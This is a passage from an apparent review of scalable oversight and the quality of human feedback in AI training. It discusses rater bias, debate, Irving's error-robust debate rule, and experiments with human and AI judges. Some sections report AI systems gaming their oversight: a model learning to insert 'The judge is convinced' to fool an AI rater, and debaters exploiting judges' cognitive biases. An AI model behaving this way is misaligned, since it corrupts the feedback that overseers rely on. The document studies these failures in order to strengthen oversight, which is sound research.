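Another reply is that a more varied pool would lower c. People with different backgrounds and sources should make different mistakes, and people who lean in opposite directions would also reduce b. Variety can be worth having even if it makes individual raters less accurate. For example, a pool with s² = 4 and c = 0.1 is more accurate with five or fewer raters than a more varied pool with s² = 5, c = 0.04 and the same b. The two are equally accurate with six raters, and the varied pool is more accurate with seven or more because its floor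 is lower by 0.2.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), some raters searched for evidence on their own, while others all looked at the same set of links. Those who searched alone agreed less with each other and were more partisan. Yet their average rating was closer to a journalist's, and this advantage became more reliable with larger panels. The researchers suggest that the shared links may have led to correlated errors. Because the experiment measured agreement with journalists, it would not detect any bias that journalists and crowdworkers share.

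A varied group of raters can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the AI judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Similarly, a group of raters recruited from ten countries may still include hardly any who know about warfarin.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how often most raters are wrong on the kinds of prompts that developers use. They would need items with known answers and many raters per item, because a few votes can't distinguish a 40% chance of being right from a 60% chance. For numerical scores, they would have to estimate b and c, which also requires known answers, because raters agree both when they are all right and when they share a mistake. They could then give the same items to pools of raters recruited in different ways and check whether the pools get the same ones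 wrong. If they do, adding that kind of variety won't lower the floor. Researchers would also have to estimate how much harm those errors do, because a 1% floor could be negligible for poems and unacceptable for medical advice.

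## The case for better raters and corrected answers

In the earlier voting example, even an unlimited crowd was right on only 80% of items, because a fifth of the items misled most of its members. Suppose a developer replaces the crowd with specialists who are right on 90% of ordinary items and 80% of misleading ones. One specialist is right on 88% of all items, and a majority vote of three is right on about 96%. On the better-raters view, developers should pay to find or train such specialists, and should correct other raters' answers when they know what mistakes those raters tend to make.

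The specialists have to be good at the misleading items in particular. If they were right 99% of the time on ordinary items but only 40% of the time on misleading ones, one specialist would be right on 87% of items, and a large panel would be right on only 80%.

### Superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope that developers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did with forecasters. The project found amateurs who predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so they weren't just lucky. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with careful practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there a year or two later.

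Forecasts are easier to score than ratings, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Irving and Askell suggest testing raters on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the raters don't. For this to work, raters who do well on the test would have to be equally good on questions that nobody can check. Expertise in one subject often doesn't carry over to another, and even within their own subject, expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Irving and Askell think skill at evaluating arguments could carry over where knowledge doesn't, but they leave this to be tested in experiments.

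Irving and Askell also conjecture that debate helps only if judges are above some threshold of ability. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. A good judge can follow arguments they could not have thought of, and so reach better answers than they would alone. But if a judge likes hearing their prejudices confirmed, the debaters win by confirming them. Debate would then amplify the strengths of judges above the threshold and the biases of those below it. They call this "only intuition". The threshold could differ from question to question, the region between success and failure could be very wide, and they don't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

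### Testing and hiring

A developer can select raters with a test of reference items. Suppose good applicants are right 80% of the time and mediocre ones 60%. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 68% of the good applicants pass, but so do 17% of the mediocre ones. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 36, 94% of the good applicants and 5% of the mediocre ones pass. The longer test works well if half of the applicants are good. If only one in twenty is good, slightly more than half of those who pass it are mediocre. Finding superjudges, if they are rare, would take an even longer test. The test also has to include enough misleading items, since an applicant can do well on the others and still share the crowd's bias.

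Irving and Askell would prefer filters that don't need known answers, and they suggest, among other things, comparing a rater's verdicts with those of other raters. This is risky when raters make the same errors. In the earlier Dawid-Skene example, a developer who hired raters based on how often they agreed with the others would have rejected the best rater and kept the two weak ones who always agreed with each other.

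Developers can also hire people for their expertise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three AI models. All of them rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 aspects of the support, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The median kappa between experts was 0.58, and the crowdworkers were less reliable than the experts or the AI models.

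People wrote the supportive replies in these conversations, so the result applies to AI outputs only by analogy. The experts' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since they could all have learned the same mistaken theory of good listening. Agreement varied widely by question, from 0.77 on how much practical advice the supporter gave to only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that raters guess when a question is about intentions, which they can't observe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the AI models, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median of 0.60. A developer might therefore use experts mainly to check an AI rater.

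### Training and time

Most of the evidence that training improves raters comes from related tasks, such as forecasting. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which trained annotators coding supportive conversations reached an agreement of 0.73 on a scale similar to kappa. They also cite evidence that detailed guidelines don't make crowdworkers more reliable, because they tend not to read them. If so, developers would do better to pay for practice with feedback than to write a longer manual. Irving and Askell also suggest trying debiasing, peer review and argument mapping (diagramming how an argument's claims support each other).

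Developers could also pay raters to spend longer on each item. Researchers often assume that hurried people judge badly. For instance, *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used people working under time limits to simulate unreliable supervision. But a rater who takes twice as long makes half as many comparisons, and AISI lists it as an open question whether the extra time is worth it.

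Under the earlier formula for random error, the information in a comparison is proportional to (1 − 2h)², where h is the error rate. Doubling the time per item therefore yields more information per hour only if it makes 1 − 2h more than √2 times as large. A rater who is right 60% of the time would have to improve to 64%, and one who is right 80% of the time to 92%. So if the aim is to reduce random error, raters who are already good should probably work fast.

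Extra time could help much more on misleading items if it raises raters' accuracy from below 50% to above it, since adding hurried votes wouldn't correct the majority. AISI also cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard choices and spend their time on the ones in between. It asks whether raters of AI outputs do this.

### Weighting answers by confidence

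Raters often have some idea of when they are guessing, but an ordinary vote doesn't record it. If it did, developers could weight each vote by the rater's stated confidence in that answer, whereas the Dawid-Skene method weights votes by each rater's overall error rates. One rater who is justifiably 90% sure would then outweigh five who are 60% sure. AISI proposes testing whether such weights improve alignment. A developer could give less weight to each rater's less confident answers, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

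*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues on how well people combine their confidence. Two people saw two brief displays of striped patches and each privately chose which display contained a patch with higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked it over and made a joint decision. When the partners were about equally good at the task, their joint decisions were more accurate than those of the better partner alone. When one was much worse, the pair did not outperform the better partner.

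Bahrami and colleagues explain this by what the partners communicate. Each person perceives a signal of some strength, with some amount of noise. In their model, a person's stated confidence is the signal divided by the noise, and the pair adds the two confidences together. If the partners' sensitivities, which are inversely proportional to their noise, are s₁ and s₂, then

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

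If the partners could communicate signal and noise separately, they could reach a joint sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never worse than the better partner alone. The confidence model gives the same result when s₁ = s₂, but it predicts that the pair will do worse than the better partner if the weaker one's sensitivity is below √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's. When partners differed a lot in sensitivity, their results were clearly below √(s₁² + s₂²) and close to the confidence model's prediction.

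Discussion still has an advantage over a rule that takes the more confident person's answer. In *Does interaction matter?*, the rule was as accurate as discussion for pairs of nearly equal reliability but less accurate for other pairs, because people who talk also consider how credible their partner's confidence is.

Confidence weighting is therefore most promising when raters are similar. In a mixed pool, developers would need reference items to find out how often each rater is right when they say they are 90% sure. Even then, weighting could make the results worse on misleading items. In the warfarin case, answer B's assured tone may make raters both wrong and confident, and weighting by confidence would then increase B's lead.

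### Correcting answers with a model of the rater

Instead of changing the raters, a developer can change how the reward model learns from their answers. One way is to add a rationality parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

With β = 1, this is the usual formula. With β = 0, raters choose at random, and with a large β they almost always choose the answer with the higher reward. Developers usually apply the same β to every comparison, which doesn't correct an error that raters share. If three-quarters of votes favour the wrong answer, its fitted score is 1.10/β higher than the right answer's, so any positive β gives the wrong ranking.

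*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the formula for how well a rater's answer is likely to match their true preferences, based on what the rater knows. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. The idea is that a reward model can learn the value of accuracy from comparisons that raters can judge, and rely less on those where raters fall back on length or tone.

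Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β according to the answer the rater chose. An AI judge looks at the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

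A comparison with a low β has little influence on the reward model, because its pull on the score gap is proportional to β. If the wrong answer gets three votes and the right answer gets one, the right answer still scores higher if its vote has more than three times the β of each of the others.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases. In one such question, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The larger dataset covered 29 biases. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question and generated the votes themselves, usually with three votes for the biased answer to one for the correct one. Before training, the AI model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training,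 the results were:

| Votes for the biased answer per correct vote | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The correction had almost no effect on a general test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, the corrected model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for models trained with a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model on that dataset, but not by a statistically significant margin.

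The improvement depended on how often the AI judge recognized the bias. Varying β raised accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples per bias to find the types that the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. Since three-quarters of the votes were wrong, most of the correct information came from the judge and these examples. A developer with such a good judge could probably have trained on its choices directly.

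Horter and colleagues also tried setting β by how likely the question was to trigger a bias, whichever answer the rater chose. This left accuracy at 9.4% on the smaller dataset, compared with 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer. A low β for the whole question weakens right and wrong votes equally, so wrong votes still outnumber right ones three to one. Gaikwad's flag for hard prompts has the same weakness. The test puts methods like the one Singhal and colleagues proposed at a disadvantage, though, because every question had the same share of wrong votes, so the reward model had no reliable comparisons to learn from.

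Real raters might also make mistakes that an AI judge wouldn't recognize as bias. For example, a rater may pick the wrong warfarin answer because they don't know the pharmacology, and the judge would have to know it to notice the mistake.

### Filters also select for a type of person

Irving and Askell warn that screening for good judges could bias who is chosen. Suppose a pool of raters is divided equally between two groups. In the first, 70% of people like blunt answers, and in the second, 30% do, so the pool as a whole is evenly split. A developer who wants fewer medical mistakes introduces a test that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second pass, perhaps because more people in the first group have a medical education. The first group now makes up 80% of the raters, and 62% of the new pool likes blunt answers, so the test meant to reduce medical mistakes also makes the model blunter.

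One reply is to use the test only for factual questions. Specialists would rate drug questions, and a broad sample of people would rate tone. But a single comparison often involves both facts and tone, so the developer would have to ask about them separately. Another reply is to restore the balance by giving the second group's votes four times the weight. This makes the average less precise, so that 100 raters weighted this way are equivalent to only 64 equally weighted ones. It also assumes the members of the second group who passed have the same tastes as those who failed.

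### Mistakes and preferences can look the same

To correct a rater's answer, a developer has to decide which part of it was a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

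A rater who chose answer B in the warfarin case may have wanted that answer. They may instead have wanted the opposite and always choose against their own preferences, or they may have no preference and simply click that way. The β formula has the same problem, because reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the earlier argument that votes can't separate quality from an unknown bias. They show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The three odd explanations of the warfarin vote are only slightly longer than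 that program, because each adds just a short instruction to it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another explanation that is about as short.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. As evidence, they point to how much detail the sensible explanation would need. In experiments on anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of anchoring would have to include such differences.

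Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable, which no observation could supply. People seem to rely on these constantly, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In the warfarin case, the developer assumes that patients don't want to bleed, and a pharmacologist can supply the rest. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead model what raters believe the AI system did, use this to interpret their feedback, and work out when the feedback remains ambiguous. For example, if a rater praised a report because they wrongly believed that the AI had checked its sources, the developer could infer that the rater values checking.

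Asking raters which of their answers were mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that even the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for an AI model to overrule people's choices, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the question about Linda, which has a provable answer, but it doesn't cover questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving. A developer who "corrected" the raters on that question might be replacing their values with its own.

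## The case for changing what raters are asked

Developers can't find specialists for every subject, and they can correct a rater's mistakes only if they know what those mistakes are. On the better-questions view, raters will stay biased on hard comparisons, so developers should use a procedure that reaches the right result despite that bias. In the warfarin case, few raters can tell which answer is correct, but nearly all could tell whether a passage from the drug's leaflet warns against taking it with ibuprofen, so a developer could ask them that instead.

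### Three designs

The simplest design gives each rater an AI assistant that points out possible flaws in an answer. For the confident warfarin answer, the assistant might quote the leaflet. The rater then only has to recognize a flaw, which is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a search for cases where a rater with an assistant does better than either a rater or an AI model alone. The speaker's team started with fact-checking, which is hard for people but has more objective answers than questions of quality.

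An assistant can mislead the rater, and this design has no second AI system to challenge it. Debate adds an opponent for that purpose, and developers train both systems to win the human judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If they are right, training the systems to win should push them towards honest arguments.

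In the third design, AI models do most of the rating and pass a few hard questions on to people. If the AI raters handle 99% of a million comparisons, people judge only 10,000. A developer who could have paid for one minute of human time on every comparison can now pay for 100 minutes on each of the 10,000.

Debate can also reduce the number of questions that people answer. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a problem into simpler ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to protect these debates against deliberately confusing arguments. If a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, checking everything would take 10,000 small questions. When the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about, a person answers just one of these questions, but a wrong answer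 can decide the whole debate.

### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for debates in which people make systematic mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Treat the people who answer questions as an oracle, which in computer science means a source that returns an answer to any question. These answers may vary and may be wrong.
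2. Assume that a full procedure, which asks people every small question, would reach a safe conclusion if they answered correctly. It is too expensive to run, so a debate selects the few questions to ask.
3. Assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction e of the questions, though nobody knows which ones.
4. Let one AI system, Alice, argue that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argue that it is false.
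5. Let Bob mark any questions he likes, up to a fraction e of the total. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he chooses.

Suppose Alice's statement is false and she could win only because people get some questions wrong. Those questions are at most a fraction e of the total, so Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers, and Alice loses. If the statement is true, Bob can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins only if her argument survives whichever questions he marks. Irving concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to a fraction e of errors.

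For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and e is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. An argument that depends on one answer fails, because Bob rewrites that answer. If any one of 150 answers would prove the statement, Bob can't rewrite them all, and Alice uses one that he left alone. An argument that needs a majority of 1,000 answers and has 700 also survives, because Bob can reduce that only to 600. The rule therefore protects against false statements, but it also rejects true ones that have only fragile arguments.

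Bob's full list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking this copy, called Cliff, whether to mark each question as it comes up. The developers reset Cliff every time, so his answers can't depend on earlier ones, and test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to work out a good strategy in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this. The rule's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

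### A fraction of which questions?

People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may learn to ask strange questions, and many of these could fall within that 1%. If half of them do, people will be wrong on half of the questions that decide debates. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make the procedure safe. Developers can run the trained debaters to find out which questions come up, but they still have to assume that people are right on all but a fraction e of them.

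In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asks how anyone could check that assumption. Nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions developers would want to ask, and accuracy on reference items may not carry over to those questions.

Wei Dai also doubts that many arguments would still work under the rule. He imagines replacing the people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite every useful answer, and Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. This assumes that Bob marks questions after hearing the claim, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff. The same could happen with warfarin, where the argument might depend on the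 answers to 30 questions about two drugs, far less than 1% of all the questions people can answer.

A developer could respond by measuring e only over questions about the subject of the debate, which would limit Bob to rewriting a small part of the relevant evidence. But people may well be wrong on more than 1% of questions about drug interactions, so the assumption that makes the rule safe is less likely to hold.

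Irving suggests two ways to set e. Developers could compare ordinary answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, which can sometimes be more accurate. This would miss mistakes the experts also make, and it requires knowing which questions to sample, which Irving admits is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise e until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", and it sets e by how much caution still allows progress instead of by how often people are wrong.

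Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate, e, is too simple a description of people, who make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. A manipulator can also choose the direction of the errors. If debaters can manipulate people by how they word their questions, e would have to be large enough to cover the worst wordings they can find.

### Checking an AI model's answers

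In the best-known early result in favour of simple AI assistance, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations in their paper *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It didn't appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read.

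Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, which makes them right 70% of the time. Suppose also that a model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. With this strategy, the pair is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of the time, even though the person never finds a mistake in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

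They then ran two experiments on subjects few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered the questions again. The model's own answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both choices, as in a one-round debate.

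According to the extended version by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, still below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments didn't significantly increase the overall gain in accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that they made people more accurate when the model was wrong. They also made people more sceptical. On average, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them.

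People got the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining information from different questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that lies competently or has consistent false beliefs.

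The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants first rated their confidence in the two choices, then read an answer from GPT-4 and updated their confidence. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a final judgement. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and in fact 75% were right. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to research.

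The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The second wave of 39, who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer, showed no significant difference. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

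After doing their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This can justify more confidence. For example, if research exposes a fifth of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones, finding no contradiction should raise confidence from 75% to about 79%. But sound research should, on average, lower confidence in wrong answers, because it sometimes exposes them. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so some of the effect could also come from misleading web pages about those questions.

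The freelancers would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4 without research. Such feedback would be worthless for training, because it wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The freelancers did distinguish them to some extent, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who did web research without seeing any AI answer. They too were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is small, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Still, the result suggests that raters should form their own judgement before seeing the AI model's, because their mistakes would then be less likely to match the model's. Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds.

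### Debates with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right 50% of the time. Someone who trusted GPT-4 in the experiment above was right 75% of the time, so the single adviser is easier to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar procedure beat people who simply saw a leading model's honest answer.

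*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not, and debate helped the human judges substantially. But most of those judges would have had no opinion about the story beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether debate can overcome a bias.

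In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people did have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources argued against each other for three rounds, and the judges could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side.

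Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Those in the debate condition read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one question. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after in both experiments:

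| Judges | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges, so scepticism didn't stop people from learning from it. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. Most of this difference arose because single advisers misled mainstream judges. When these judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

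In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it. This is especially relevant to shared errors, because adding votes makes the majority less accurate when judges are right less than half the time. When the researchers combined the judgements of small groups by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

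Some of the improvement could have come from confused judges switching answers at random, which would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% towards 50%, but not past it. The final accuracy was 57.6%, but with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true figure could be below 50%. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

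Debaters can exploit biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four styles meant to exploit a bias: emphasizing certain information early, adding length, using jargon or including logical fallacies. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual styles ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

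Liu and colleagues applied these styles equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so an honest debater could use them too. If both sides become equally good at using them, the effects might cancel out. But the result challenges the assumption that the truth has an advantage in debate. It also fits Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate amplifies the biases of judges below some threshold of ability. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary piece of jargon probably has a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever changes verdicts, over many more attempts.

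### AI models as raters

AI raters don't get tired and often have more knowledge than crowdworkers. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, standard AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as human judges (70.1%), and AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. But in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges beat AI judges in every format. Those AI judges hadn't seen the stories, so they couldn't have had the answers in advance.

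Carro and colleagues' AI judges answered many of the questions correctly before the debate, and debate didn't reliably help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The researchers caution that this may partly be because the model was following the instruction. Even so, if a developer tells an AI rater to adopt a certain viewpoint, good arguments may not change its verdicts.

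AI raters have some of the same biases as people. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that they favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and Recchia and colleagues note that several studies have found confirmation bias in AI models. Replacing people with AI raters may therefore not remove the preference for the long, confident warfarin answer.

AI judges may also be too willing to accept wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions were acceptances of wrong answers, and the rest were rejections of correct ones. In those conditions, a developer who sent people only the rejected answers would miss most of the judges' errors.

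Another option is to send human raters the questions that divide a panel of AI raters. This fails when the AI raters all make the same mistake, and as we have seen, nine AI judges can count as about two independent ones. Discussion among the judges can make the problem worse. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

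An AI model can also learn to fool an AI rater during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model trained without an opponent learned to impersonate others and to insert comments such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent, and then letting the model reply to it, made training more robust. A standard judge that saw the answer and the criticism led to nearly the same accuracy as a weakened judge that also saw the reply. But in both cases, the judge's verdicts became less reliable at a similar rate as training continued.

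### Combining evidence that shares a source

All three designs produce many small judgements that someone has to combine into a conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents do AI safety research, people could combine the results wrongly and become overconfident that a system is safe, even if every result is correct. The risk may be greater than with human researchers, whose outputs are probably less correlated. The paper adds that training pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

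Suppose that five AI checks all pass a model as safe, and that each check is nine times as likely to pass a safe model as an unsafe one. If the checks err independently, together they multiply the odds that the model is safe by 9⁵, or about 59,000. If all five rely on the same reasoning and always agree, they multiply the odds by only 9. The correct multiplier is usually somewhere in between, and we can't work it out from the five verdicts alone. According to the post version of the argument, debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, a judge who sees only one branch of a debate can't know that the other branches depend on the same doubtful assumption.

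Irving's rule avoids part of this problem because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. The rule would still work if all the human mistakes concerned a single drug, as long as they affected no more than a fraction e of the questions. But it only tests whether an argument still holds with that many errors. A developer who wants to know how likely a model is to be safe would still have to estimate how strongly the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

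## How far raters share the same biases

Whether a developer can trust a large pool of raters depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, and only experiments can show that. Most experiments so far measure a pool's average bias, b in the earlier formula. Averaging votes doesn't remove this bias, even if only some raters have it. If one rater in five always picks the more confident answer and the others judge fairly, the votes are skewed as much as if every rater automatically picked the more confident answer a fifth of the time and otherwise judged fairly. The correlation c between two raters' errors on the same answer is harder to measure.

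### Confidence hides mistakes

In the warfarin example, raters mistook confidence for knowledge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether real raters do this. They had AI models summarize news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found in 1,500 answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

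The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest when the answer sounded sure of itself. The table shows how many percentage points lower the crowdworkers' error rates were:

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors | Misreporting information from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| No instruction | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| Assertive | 22.3 | 16.9 |

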